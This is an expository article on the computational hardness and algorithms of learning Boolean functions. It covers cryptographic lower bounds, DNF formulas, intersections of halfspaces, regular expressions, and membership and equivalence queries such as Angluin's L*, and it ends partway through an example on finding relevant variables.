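Klivans and Sherstov expressed this test as an AND of simple rules. The three binary digits of W contribute 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 to the product. Whole numbers do not affect the test, so 1.2 can be replaced by 0.2. The sum S is then 1.1 for W = 7 and 0.5 for W = 5. The test succeeds if S avoids the range from 1/4 to 3/4, the range from 5/4 to 7/4, and so on. Avoiding the first range means that

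(S − 1/2)² > 1/16,

which is a polynomial threshold function of degree 2 and therefore a halfspace over products of pairs of bits. The whole test is an intersection (an AND) of halfspaces. Eve can compute these products for her examples, as she did with the repeated squares.

So if the lattice problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any fixed c > 0. Circuits with two layers of majority gates are also hard to learn under this assumption. If the lattice problem takes time 2^(n^a) for some fixed a > 0, then even intersections of (log n)^b halfspaces are hard to learn for some constant b. Klivans and Sherstov used Regev's other cipher to prove a version that assumes certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, which could factor large integers quickly.

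The products are essential to the proof because, without them, the decryption functions of both ciphers contain parities of many bits, which no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute. Polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute such parities either, so these ciphers do not show that DNF formulas are hard to learn.

In *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions* (2010), Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson designed ciphers that are even easier to decrypt. The decrypted bit depends on only about log n bits of the ciphertext, and the private key determines which ones. If these ciphers are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn functions that depend on O(log n) of their n variables.

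Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's assumptions are about random combinatorial problems, such as solving linear equations that each involve few variables and sometimes contain errors. These problems have a much shorter history in cryptography than factoring. They tested the assumptions against several families of algorithms, including semidefinite programming and low-degree polynomials. The 2026 hardness result for juntas reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that learning with errors is hard, a problem cryptographers have studied much more.

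### Are the hard inputs artificial?

In Kearns and Valiant's examples, every input is a list of repeated squares, and a random string of the same length almost never has this form. One can fairly object that nobody needs to learn from such data. Kharitonov raised this objection in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993), including against his joint work with Angluin. He then proved that, if factoring Blum integers is hard, formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can make membership queries.

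His proof uses a pseudorandom generator due to Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub. The generator repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by N, and outputs the last binary digit of each number in the sequence. For example, with N = 33 = 3 × 11 and a starting value of 4, the sequence is 4, 16, 25, 31 and then 4 again, so the output begins 0, 0, 1, 1. For large N, any fast test for distinguishing the output from random bits would give a fast way to factor N.

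In Kharitonov's class, the input is a position in this sequence, and the function returns the digit there. The security proof covers only a stretch of polynomial length, so each function uses only the last k bits of its input, which gives it 2^k positions. The class contains functions for every k up to n. If n = 100, a learner that takes n² = 10,000 steps can see at most 1 percent of the digits of a function with about n³ = 1,000,000 positions, and it cannot predict the others noticeably better than chance without breaking the generator. A slower learner could memorise all million digits, but the class also contains functions with more positions, so no polynomial time limit is enough for the whole class.

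Kharitonov then extended the proof to other distributions. If two independent draws from a distribution are equal with probability at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, a learner can gain a small advantage over random guessing on any class by remembering one example and guessing on all others. He showed that formulas are hard to learn with even a small advantage under every distribution without this property. This version assumes that small circuits cannot factor Blum integers, even if a separate circuit is designed for each input length.

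Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do arithmetic on such large numbers, so Kharitonov used a much smaller N for them, with about (log n)^b bits for some constant b. If factoring an m-bit Blum integer takes time 2^(m^a) for some fixed a > 0, factoring N takes more than polynomial time when b is large enough. He concluded that learning circuits of sufficiently large depth d under the uniform distribution takes time at least 2^((log n)^(βd)), for some constant β > 0. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan already had an algorithm whose running time has the same form with a larger constant in place of β, so under the factoring assumption their algorithm can be improved only to a limited extent.

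Kharitonov did not say how large d has to be. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Benny Applebaum and Pavel Raykov later proved that depth 3 is enough, assuming that a particular candidate generator is secure. In *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019), Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram proved hardness results for constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution that hold even for learners with quantum computers, assuming that a lattice problem is hard for those computers.

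Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, gave constant-depth threshold circuits that compute pseudorandom functions. A single family is then hard for all polynomial-time learners, whereas Kharitonov needed a larger k for learners with longer running times. In a simplified version, the key is a list of secret numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7. The input 101 selects the first and third, whose product is 21, and the function's value is 2^21 modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so this equals 2^10 modulo 23, which is 12.

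The repeated squares of 2 are 2, 4, 16 and 3, and 2^10 is 4 × 3. The base 2 is the same for every input, so the circuit can store these squares. Kearns and Valiant had to put them into the input because their base was the ciphertext. Storing the squares in the circuit allows Naor and Reingold's functions to be hard on uniformly random inputs. Their proofs assume either that factoring is hard or that nobody can efficiently distinguish g^(ab) from a random power of g, given g^a and g^b. Servedio reports that five layers of majority gates are enough for such functions if factoring Blum integers is hard.

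The table shows which results hold for uniform inputs and which need specially constructed ones.

| Class that is hard to learn | Inputs | Queries allowed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of polynomial size | Uniform | Yes | One-way functions exist |
| Formulas; constant-depth threshold circuits | Uniform | Yes | Factoring Blum integers is hard |
| Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Uniform | Yes | Factoring m-bit Blum integers takes time 2^(m^a) |
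| Finite automata | Constructed from repeated squares | No | RSA is secure, or factoring Blum integers or recognising quadratic residues is hard |
| Intersections of n^c halfspaces | Ciphertexts with products of bits | No | Finding short lattice vectors is hard |
| Functions of O(log n) variables | Ciphertexts | No | Certain random combinatorial problems are hard |

The functions in the uniform results are still somewhat artificial, because they contain secret keys. Practical functions such as mail filters are not designed to output the digits of a cryptographic generator, and the formulas that describe everyday concepts may be much easier to learn. Still, Kharitonov's theorem shows that uniform inputs would not make the class of all formulas learnable, so an efficient learner with a guarantee has to assume something about the target as well as the data. These proofs do not rule out efficient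 learners for intersections of halfspaces or functions of few variables when the inputs are uniform.

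## DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces

Cryptographic assumptions rule out fast learners for Boolean formulas in general, while the elimination algorithm can learn DNF formulas whose terms are short. DNF formulas with polynomially many terms of any length lie in between. For decades after Valiant's paper, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for learning them or much evidence against one. Valiant had also argued that people find DNF formulas natural, so the class became the field's standard test case.

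Learning a small DNF formula does not require many examples. There are at most 3^10,000 DNF formulas with 100 terms over 100 variables, so by the consistent-hypothesis bound, about 220,000 examples are enough for 95 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. Finding some DNF formula that fits the examples is also easy, because the learner can turn each positive example into a term that accepts only that input and take the OR of these terms. But this formula rejects every input the learner has not seen.

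Kearns and colleagues point out that doing slightly better than this would be enough to learn DNF formulas. If an algorithm could always fit m examples with a formula whose size grows only like m^0.99, times a fixed power of the target's size, it would succeed, because a formula much shorter than the data is unlikely to fit by accident.

Forbidding negations or repeated variables doesn't make DNF formulas easier to learn either. The doubling trick turns the mail rule into (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND z3), where z3 is always the opposite of x3. This formula still uses x1 twice, so Kearns and colleagues also give the learner identical copies of each variable. With a copy y1 of x1, the rule becomes (x1 AND x2) OR (y1 AND z3). A distribution-free learner for monotone DNF formulas in which each variable occurs only once would therefore learn all DNF formulas.

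### Reducing the exponent to the cube root of n

A learner that memorises the label of every input needs about 2^n steps. In 1996 Nader Bshouty reduced the exponent from n to about √n, and three years later Jun Tarui and Tatsuie Tsukiji reached a similar running time with a different method. In 2001 Adam Klivans and Servedio reduced the exponent to about n^(1/3), with an algorithm that learns DNF formulas with s terms in time 2^O(n^(1/3) log n log s). According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), nobody had improved on this running time in over two decades.

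Klivans and Servedio proved that every DNF formula with s terms over n variables is the sign of a polynomial of degree about n^(1/3) log s. A learner can therefore use linear programming to find a polynomial whose sign matches the examples, treating each product of variables as a separate feature.

To build the polynomial, they first use a decision tree to remove long terms, as Bshouty had done. A term is long if it has more than t literals. There are only 2n literals, so some literal occurs in at least a t/(2n) fraction of the long terms. The tree tests that literal's variable. If the literal is false, every long term containing it is false and drops out. If it is true, the tree continues with one fewer variable.

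Along any path, at most about (2n/t) ln s tests can remove long terms before none are left. Only these tests can raise the tree's rank, so the rank is at most (2n/t) ln s + 1. Each leaf now holds a DNF formula with short terms, which can be written as the sign of a polynomial of degree t. A tree of rank r is also an r-decision list, so giving earlier rules larger weights combines the leaf polynomials into one polynomial of degree at most r + t. With t near √n, both r and t are about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches Bshouty's exponent.

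Klivans and Servedio's improvement was to replace t by roughly √t at the leaves. Take a term with five literals, and let y be the number of them that are true. The polynomial y²/8 − 1 has these values:

| True literals y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y²/8 − 1 | −1 | −0.875 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 2.125 |

Let y be the number of true literals in a term of five. The polynomial stays between −1 and 1 for y up to 4, so its square is at most 1 there, but at y = 5 its square is more than 4.5. If a formula has four such terms, the sum of their four squares is at most 4 when no term is true and more than 4.5 when at least one is. A polynomial of degree 4 therefore separates the two cases, while multiplying out the terms needs degree 5.

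The saving grows with the length of the terms. The polynomial in the table is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. Chebyshev polynomials stay small on an interval and then rise as fast as their degree allows. For a term with t literals, a degree of about √t is enough to make the value jump from 1 to 2 when the term is satisfied. Raising the result to a power of about log s makes the value for a satisfied term outweigh the values for all the other terms together. The leaves then have degree about √t log s, and setting t = n^(2/3) makes both this degree and the rank about n^(1/3) log s.

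The algorithm is impractical at ordinary sizes. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 terms, the bound on the rank is 139, and there are more than 10^170 products of up to 139 variables. The algorithm matters more because it limits how hard the problem can be. For example, any assumption implying that learning polynomial-size DNF formulas takes time 2^(n^0.4) would be false.

### Why polynomials can do no better

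Minsky and Papert had already found a DNF formula that requires a polynomial of degree about n^(1/3). Its variables are divided into m blocks of 4m² each, and it is true if at least one block contains no 1s. The formula has m terms, one for each block.

For m = 2 there are two blocks of 16 variables. Suppose that a polynomial of degree d is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. Averaging it over all ways of rearranging the variables within each block keeps the signs correct and leaves a polynomial, still of degree at most d, in just two quantities. These are the numbers of 1s in the two blocks, a and b. Now substitute a = (q − 1)² and b = (q − 3)²:

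| q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign | − | + | − | + | − |

The result is a polynomial in q that changes sign four times, so its degree is at least 4. The substitution at most doubles the degree, so d is at least 2. With m blocks, the same argument gives 2m sign changes, so d is at least m. The number of variables n is 4m³, so d is at least (n/4)^(1/3).

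In 2008 Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov proved that giving the linear program better features than products of variables does not avoid this limit either. If every DNF formula of polynomial size is a halfspace over a fixed list of features, the list must contain at least 2^(c n^(1/3)) features, for some constant c > 0. A much faster algorithm would have to do something other than fit a halfspace to a fixed list of features. Neither result shows that DNF formulas are hard for other kinds of algorithm.

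### Intersections of halfspaces

The negation of a DNF formula with s terms is a CNF formula with s clauses. Each clause is a halfspace, since an OR of literals is true when the number of true literals is at least 1. Intersections of s halfspaces are therefore at least as hard to learn as DNF formulas with s terms.

Learning the intersection of even two halfspaces is difficult. A positive example satisfies both, and a negative example violates at least one, but the learner cannot tell which from the label. Researchers have called this the credit assignment problem since Eric Baum's work on it in 1990. If the learner knew which halfspace each negative example violated, it could find both by linear programming.

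In 2002 Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio used polynomials to learn intersections of halfspaces with small whole-number weights. For each halfspace, let z be the weighted sum minus the threshold, so that the halfspace outputs 1 when z is positive. With two halfspaces, adding the two values of z does not work, because a large positive value can outweigh a small negative one. A ratio of polynomials can make the values similar in size while keeping their signs.

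Here is a simplified version. Suppose that z is always a nonzero whole number between −1,024 and 1,024, and let

A(z) = (z − 1)² (z − 2)² (z − 4)² ⋯ (z − 512)²,

with one factor for each power of 2. If z is positive, it lies between one of these powers and its double. The factor for that power is at most one ninth of the matching factor in A(−z), and no other factor is larger than its match. So the ratio

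R(z) = A(−z) / (A(z) + A(−z))

is at least 0.9 when z is positive, and by symmetry at most 0.1 when z is negative. For two halfspaces, R(z1) + R(z2) is at least 1.8 if both output 1, and at most 1.1 otherwise. Multiplying by the denominators, which are always positive, gives a polynomial of degree 40 whose sign is the intersection. The degree does not depend on the number of variables, and doubling the range of z increases it by only 4.

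For k halfspaces whose weights add up to at most w, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio obtained a running time of n^O(k log k log w). With two halfspaces and weights polynomial in n, this is n^O(log n). But some halfspaces need weights of roughly n^(n/2), which makes log w larger than n. Sherstov later proved that some intersections of two halfspaces need polynomials of degree proportional to n. For these, linear programming over products of variables is hardly faster than memorising every input.

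### Guessing a direction

The algorithm of Alman and colleagues avoids polynomials and attacks the credit assignment problem directly. It looks for a region of the input space in which one of the two halfspaces, h1, almost always gives the same output. There are two cases:

- If h1 is almost always 0 in the region, so is the intersection, and the learner predicts 0 there.
- If h1 is almost always 1, the labels in the region are almost all the labels of the other halfspace, which linear programming can learn.

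Outside the region, the learner predicts the more common label. The region may contain only about a 2^(−√n) fraction of the examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the advantage over random guessing is then equally small. Boosting turns this advantage into high accuracy but takes about 2^√n repetitions.

To find the region, the learner picks a random direction g and takes all the inputs that lie far enough in that direction. Let w be the direction that defines h1, and suppose all inputs have length 1. A random g usually has almost no component along w, but with probability about 2^(−√n) the component is at least α, which is of order √(log n)/n^(1/4). The learner cannot tell in advance which directions have this large a component, so it tries enough of them to include one and tests the resulting rules on the data.

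When g is lucky, inputs on which h1 is 1 are more likely to fall in the region. If an input x lies on the positive side of h1, about 1/√n from the boundary, the lucky component raises g · x by about α/√n on average. The region starts at α/10, which is far out in the tail of the distribution of g · x because the random spread is only about 1/√n. This far out, the small shift multiplies the probability that x falls in the region by about e^(√n α²/10), which is a power of n for the chosen α. Alman and colleagues set the constants so that such an input is at least n³ times as likely to fall in the region as one on which h1 is 0.

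The √n in the running time comes from the value of α. With a smaller α, the region would not separate the two kinds of input, and with a larger one, lucky guesses would be too rare. The argument also works only if about 1 in n inputs lie at that distance from the boundary. An unknown distribution may not have this property, so the algorithm first spreads the inputs out with a linear transformation called a Forster transform. If too many inputs lie on the negative side, it uses the opposite region.

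The extension to any function of k halfspaces needs a region in which all k are almost constant. Fixing them one at a time can fail, because the region that fixes h2 contains only a tiny fraction of the region that fixed h1, and h1 may take its less common value on most of that fraction. Alman and colleagues showed that if this happens, many inputs must lie unusually far from the boundary of h2. That makes h2 easier to fix, so the algorithm starts again with h2 first. The distances grow with each restart but cannot exceed 1, so the restarts soon end.

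The total time is 2^(√n (log n)^O(k)), the first 2^o(n) guarantee even for k = 2. Once k reaches some constant times log n/log log n, the bound is no better than 2^n, so it does not improve the running time for DNF formulas with polynomially many terms.

### Random formulas as training data

The evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm comes largely from random satisfiability problems. A K-SAT formula is a CNF formula with K literals in every clause. If the clauses are random and there are enough of them (five per variable are plenty for K = 3), almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. A refutation algorithm must reject most of these random formulas as unsatisfiable, but never reject a formula that has a satisfying assignment.

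In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz connected refutation to learning by turning each clause into an example and the unknown assignment into the rule to be learned. Suppose that there are four variables, v1 to v4. An example has eight bits, one for each variable and one for each negation, which show the literals that the clause contains. The clause v1 OR v4 OR NOT v3 becomes 10010010. The assignment 1100 makes v1, v2, NOT v3 and NOT v4 true, so it satisfies a clause exactly when

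x1 OR x2 OR x7 OR x8

is true of the example. Each assignment gives a different rule of this form.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz considered all types of constraint on K literals, not only clauses. They assumed, roughly, that a type is hard to refute if one has to fix many of its variables to make it certainly false. From this they derived that DNF formulas are hard to learn, and so are intersections of any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly.

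The assumption was too broad. It suggested, for example, that constraints of the form "more than half of these 101 literals are true" are hard to refute, because making one certainly false requires setting 51 of its literals to false. But an assignment that satisfies every constraint makes at least 51 of every 101 literals true, or about 50.5 percent. In a large random collection, each variable occurs about as often with a negation as without, so no assignment can make much more than 50 percent of all the literals true. Simple counting therefore refutes the collection.

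In 2015 Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer gave a general criterion for when such methods work, and so refuted the assumption. The criterion depends on how closely the satisfying patterns of a constraint can imitate coin flips. If every satisfying pattern has more than half of its literals true, they cannot imitate coin flips well, because the average literal is true too often. The satisfying patterns of an ordinary clause can do so much more closely. Every pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies a clause, and if one of these patterns is chosen at random, any K − 1 of its literals behave exactly like independent coin flips. For K-SAT, the fast refutation methods in their paper need about n^(K/2) clauses.

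Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz recovered the result for DNF formulas in 2016, assuming only that random K-SAT is hard. More exactly, they assumed that for every power n^d, there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses. A learner would lead to a refutation algorithm as follows:

1. Split the clauses of the given formula into groups of M, and label each group 1.
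2. Draw an equal number of groups of M random clauses, and label each of these 0.
3. Mix all the groups, train the learner on a small part of them, and test its hypothesis on the rest.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, it satisfies every group labeled 1 and almost certainly fails to satisfy the random groups. For K = 3, it satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of 100 random clauses with probability below two in a million. The rule "the assignment satisfies every clause in the group" then fits all the labels. This rule is a CNF formula with M clauses, so the learner has to succeed, and its hypothesis does well on the test.

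If the formula is random, the groups labeled 1 are no different from those labeled 0. The labels are then coin flips, and no learner can predict those it has not seen. A good test score therefore shows that the formula was not random.

M has to grow faster than log n because the number of random groups may be any power of n, and M must be large enough that none of them satisfies the rule by accident. Swapping the labels turns the CNF formula into a DNF formula with M terms. So under the K-SAT assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas if the number of terms may grow faster than log n. The same is true of intersections of that many halfspaces, and both results hold whatever form the learner's answer takes. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in 2026 does not affect them, since they require only that refuting random formulas takes more than polynomial time.

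Salil Vadhan proved in 2017 that learning a class is equivalent to a refutation problem in which the labels are either genuine or random, so refutation algorithms also give learners. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) recounts this result and applies Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's reduction to nondeterministic learners, which may make lucky guesses. The paper connects the hardness of learning DNF formulas for these learners to the assumption that random K-SAT is hard to refute even for algorithms that combine lucky guesses with random choices.

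### Fewer terms from newer assumptions

Daniely and Gal Vardi lowered the number of terms further in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*. A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from only K bits of a secret seed. The choice of bits is random and public, and the same formula combines them for every output. A popular candidate takes five seed bits a, b, c, d and e, and outputs the parity of a, b, c and (d AND e).

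Each output bit gives one labelled example. The input identifies the five seed bits that determine the output bit, with one block of n variables for each of the five positions, and the label is the output bit. The unknown rule depends only on the seed. Of the 32 possible values of five bits, 16 make the output 1, and each of these gives one term of a DNF formula. The term is an AND of five conditions such as "the first selected seed bit is 1". Each condition is itself an AND. This one, for example, is true exactly when the first block selects none of the seed bits that are 0. So a formula with 16 terms produces all the labels, and a learner that could predict them would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

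This does not conflict with the k-CNF algorithm, which learns DNF formulas with 16 terms in time n^O(16). The five-bit generator is a plausible candidate only for outputs of up to about n^1.5 bits, so it rules out only learners that need fewer examples than that. Longer outputs require a larger K and therefore more terms. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that for every power n^t there is a constant K such that n^t examples are not enough for an efficient learner of DNF formulas with at most 2^K terms. So no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly. The same holds for intersections of halfspaces.

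This approach requires the stronger assumption that local generators remain secure for outputs of any polynomial length, and researchers have much less experience with these generators than with factoring. In 2025, Benny Applebaum and colleagues proved that polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn if sparse learning parity with noise is hard. This problem is to solve linear equations modulo 2 when each equation involves only a few variables and a small fraction of the right-hand sides are wrong. The 2026 result based on learning with errors also covers DNF formulas with n terms, because any function of log₂ n variables can be written as a DNF formula with at most n terms.

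Stefan Tiegel showed in 2024 that the hardness of worst-case lattice problems, the oldest of these foundations, is enough to rule out polynomial-time learning of intersections of halfspaces once the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log n. None of these results shows that learning an intersection of two halfspaces, or any other fixed number, requires more than polynomial time. When Alman and colleagues published their algorithm in March 2026, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for two halfspaces either.

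The known upper and lower bounds for DNF formulas are also far apart. A decision tree with n leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most n terms, one for each path to an output of 1, so the lower bound from learning with errors for trees also applies to DNF formulas. That bound is only slightly more than polynomial, while Klivans and Servedio's algorithm takes time 2^(n^(1/3)), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm with a running time of n^O(log n) would not contradict any of the assumptions in this form.

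### Regular expressions

A regular expression describes a set of strings using concatenation, alternatives and repetition. Programmers use regular expressions to find phone numbers in a document or to check that a form contains a valid date. If a program could learn them from examples, someone could mark the house number in a few addresses and the program would find it in the rest. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the hardness of learning DNF formulas implies that no efficient algorithm can learn regular expressions in general.

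They rewrote each term of a DNF formula as a pattern with one symbol for each variable. The symbol is 1 if the variable occurs in the term, 0 if its negation does, and (0|1), meaning "0 or 1", if neither does. The mail rule, (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x3), becomes

11(0|1) | 1(0|1)0.

Any DNF formula can be written as a regular expression that matches exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. For a formula with m terms over n variables, the expression's length is proportional to mn, so a learner for regular expressions would also learn DNF formulas. Therefore, if the assumption about random K-SAT, local generators or sparse noisy parities holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn regular expressions, even if its output can take another form.

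Kearns and Valiant's result about finite automata was not enough to prove that regular expressions are hard to learn, although automata and regular expressions describe the same sets of strings. Turning an automaton into an expression can make it exponentially longer, and a learner for expressions may take time that grows with the expression's length. A short automaton that is hard to learn might therefore have only very long expressions, which would give the learner more time.

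Attias and colleagues' translation uses only concatenation and alternatives, so removing repetition would not make regular expressions learnable, even though they could then describe only finite sets of strings.

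## What asking questions adds

The evidence that DNF formulas cannot be learned efficiently applies to learners that receive only random examples. Valiant's 1984 learner could also call ORACLE, which answers harder questions than a modern membership query does. So although one theorem in his paper appears to show that such a learner can handle every DNF formula, it does not settle whether a learner with membership queries can.

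In a membership query, the learner gives a value for every variable and receives the label of that input. ORACLE also accepts inputs that leave some variables unspecified, and it returns 1 only if every way of filling them in gives a positive input.

### Monotone DNF formulas

Valiant's algorithm for monotone DNF formulas starts with a hypothesis that rejects everything and adds one term at a time. When EXAMPLES returns a positive example that the hypothesis misses, the algorithm goes through the values in that example and erases each one that ORACLE shows to be unnecessary. Suppose that the target is x1x2 OR x3, over four variables, and the first example is 1101:

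| Call to ORACLE | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *101 | 0 | Keep the value of x1 |
| 1*01 | 0 | Keep the value of x2 |
| 11*1 | 1 | Erase the value of x3 |
| 11** | 1 | Erase the value of x4 |

This leaves `11**`, so the algorithm adds the term x1x2. If the next example that the hypothesis misses is `0010`, the same procedure leaves `**1*`, which gives the term x3. The hypothesis is now correct, after eight calls.

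Each term found this way is a prime implicant of the target, meaning that the term implies the target but would not if any literal were removed. A monotone DNF formula has at most as many prime implicants as terms. The algorithm never finds the same one twice, because it only works on examples that its current terms reject. It therefore makes at most as many corrections as the target has terms, and the urn argument applies. With two terms and h = 100, about 1,321 examples and eight calls are enough.

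For monotone formulas, a modern membership query can replace ORACLE. Changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive example of a monotone formula into a negative one, so if 1100 is positive, every input of the form 11** is positive too. The learner can therefore ask about 11** by filling the unspecified bits with 0s and querying 1100. This makes monotone DNF formulas efficiently learnable with membership queries, although learning them from random examples alone is as hard as learning all DNF formulas.

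### Why this does not cover all DNF formulas

Valiant's Theorem B' applies the same algorithm to unrestricted DNF formulas, provided that the random examples have no gaps. The calls to ORACLE still have gaps, and filling them with 0s no longer works when the formula contains negations. For example, the message 110 is suspicious under the mail rule x1 AND (x2 OR NOT x3). It stays suspicious if only its second bit changes (100) or only its third (111), but not if both change (101). To be sure that it can erase j values together, a learner with membership queries may have to check 2^j inputs.

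Even a teacher who knows the formula cannot always answer quickly. A call in which every variable is undetermined amounts to asking whether the formula is true of all inputs, which is NP-hard to decide for a DNF formula. Valiant acknowledged this difficulty, and his theorem shows only that someone who has a working ORACLE could use it to teach the formula to someone else.

There is also a problem with the running time. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes it as polynomial in the number of prime implicants, which can be exponentially larger than the number of terms once negations are allowed. For example, the formula

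(x1 AND y1) OR (NOT x1 AND x2 AND y2) OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x2 AND y3)

has three terms but seven prime implicants, one of which is y1y2y3. Extending the pattern to 20 terms gives 1,048,575 prime implicants.

### Stronger oracles

Valiant's third theorem is about formulas in which each variable occurs only once, such as (x1 OR x2) AND x3. The learner always finds exactly the right formula, but it needs two oracles in addition to ORACLE. One takes a term and reports whether some prime implicant contains it. The other takes two sets of variables and reports whether every prime implicant that contains a variable from the first set also contains a variable from the second.

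The algorithm builds the formula from the variables upwards, alternating between ORs and ANDs. In the example, the prime implicants are x1x3 and x2x3. Since x1 and x2 each form a prime implicant with x3, the algorithm joins x1 and x2 with an OR. The prime implicants that contain x1 or x2 are the same ones that contain x3, so it then joins (x1 OR x2) to x3 with an AND. With t variables, the algorithm makes on the order of t³ calls. Researchers later found an algorithm for the same class that needs only membership queries and random examples.

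Even stronger oracles would make the whole learning problem easy by leaving the hard computation to the teacher. Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, considers a learner that may ask whether any formula u of its choice implies the target, and whether the target implies u. A formula u is unsatisfiable exactly when u implies the target and the target implies NOT u, so two questions settle whether u is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. With polynomially many such questions, a randomised learner can learn all small circuits in polynomial time.

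### Exact learning

Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale University, replaced random examples with a second kind of question, the equivalence query. The learner proposes a hypothesis and asks whether it equals the target. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. The learner must end with exactly the right function, whatever counterexamples it receives.

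Angluin's version of Valiant's algorithm learns a monotone DNF formula with m terms over n variables using at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. Without the counterexamples that equivalence queries return, a learner could need exponentially many questions. For example, the target might be x1y1 OR x2y2 OR ... OR xnyn plus one more term that contains either xi or yi from each pair. There are 2^n possible extra terms, and each makes just one further input positive. If equivalence queries returned only yes or no, each "no" would rule out at most one of these terms, and the learner could need 2^n − 1 questions.

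Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect an expert to answer equivalence queries, so she showed how random examples can replace them. Instead of making its i-th equivalence query, the learner tests the hypothesis on

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random examples. If one of them contradicts the hypothesis, it serves as the counterexample. If none does, the learner stops. A hypothesis with error ε or more passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. For 95 percent accuracy and 99 percent confidence, the first test takes 106 examples and the tenth takes 231. Every efficient exact learner with membership queries therefore gives an efficient PAC learner with membership queries.

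The converse is false, because some targets are easy to PAC learn but hard to learn exactly. If the target is true of just one n-bit input, like a password, an exact learner may need 2^n − 1 questions. A PAC learner looks for the password in a modest random sample. If the password isn't there, the learner can guess any input it hasn't seen. A wrong guess errs only on that input and the password, which are both probably rare.

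### Finite automata

Kearns and Valiant's result implies that learning finite automata efficiently from random examples would break RSA. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns them exactly in polynomial time using membership and equivalence queries. Fisman writes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (2018) that neither kind of query is enough on its own.

The learner cannot see the automaton's states, so it represents each one by a prefix, a string that leads there from the start. If adding the same suffix to two prefixes produces one string that the automaton accepts and one that it rejects, the prefixes must lead to different states. L* records the answers to its queries in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix.

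Suppose that the target accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, which takes two states. The learner starts with the empty string as its only suffix, so each entry simply says whether the automaton accepts the prefix:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| Empty string | Reject |
| 0 | Reject |
| 1 | Accept |
| 10 | Accept |
| 11 | Reject |

The rows for the empty string and 1 differ, so the two strings lead to different states. The learner then extends each prefix by one symbol. The rows for 0 and 11 match the row for the empty string, and the row for 10 matches the row for 1. This gives an automaton in which reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged and reading a 1 switches between the two states. The equivalence query confirms that this automaton is correct.

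An automaton with more states may need counterexamples. Suppose that the target accepts when the number of 1s leaves remainder 2 after division by 3. It rejects the empty string, 0 and 1, so the first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample is 11. The hypothesis treats the prefix 1 as equivalent to the empty string, so the learner replaces the first 1 in the counterexample by the empty string and asks about what is left. The target accepts 11 but rejects 1. The two prefixes therefore lead to different states, and the suffix 1 distinguishes them. With that suffix as a new column, the table shows three states:

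| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Reject | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Accept |
| 11 | Accept | Reject |

In longer counterexamples, the learner uses binary search to find where the answer changes. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, and the table never has more distinct rows than the smallest correct automaton has states. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives explicit bounds. For 100 states, inputs of 0s and 1s, and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the algorithm needs at most 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries.

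The notes also apply L* to intersections of halfspaces. An automaton can read the input bit by bit while keeping a running total for each halfspace. If the weights are whole numbers of polynomial size, each total has only polynomially many possible values, so L* learns the intersection of any fixed number of halfspaces in polynomial time. The polynomial method described earlier, which uses only random examples, takes time n^O(log n) for two such halfspaces.

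### Finding the variables that matter

Binary search also removes the main obstacle to learning juntas. Suppose that the target is x3 AND x6, over eight variables, and that the learner knows that 11111111 is positive and 00000000 is negative. It asks about inputs between the two:

1. 00001111 is negative, so some variable among the first four matters.
2. 00111111 is positive, so the third or the fourth matters.
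3. 00011111 is negative. It differs from 00111111 only in the third bit, so x3 matters.

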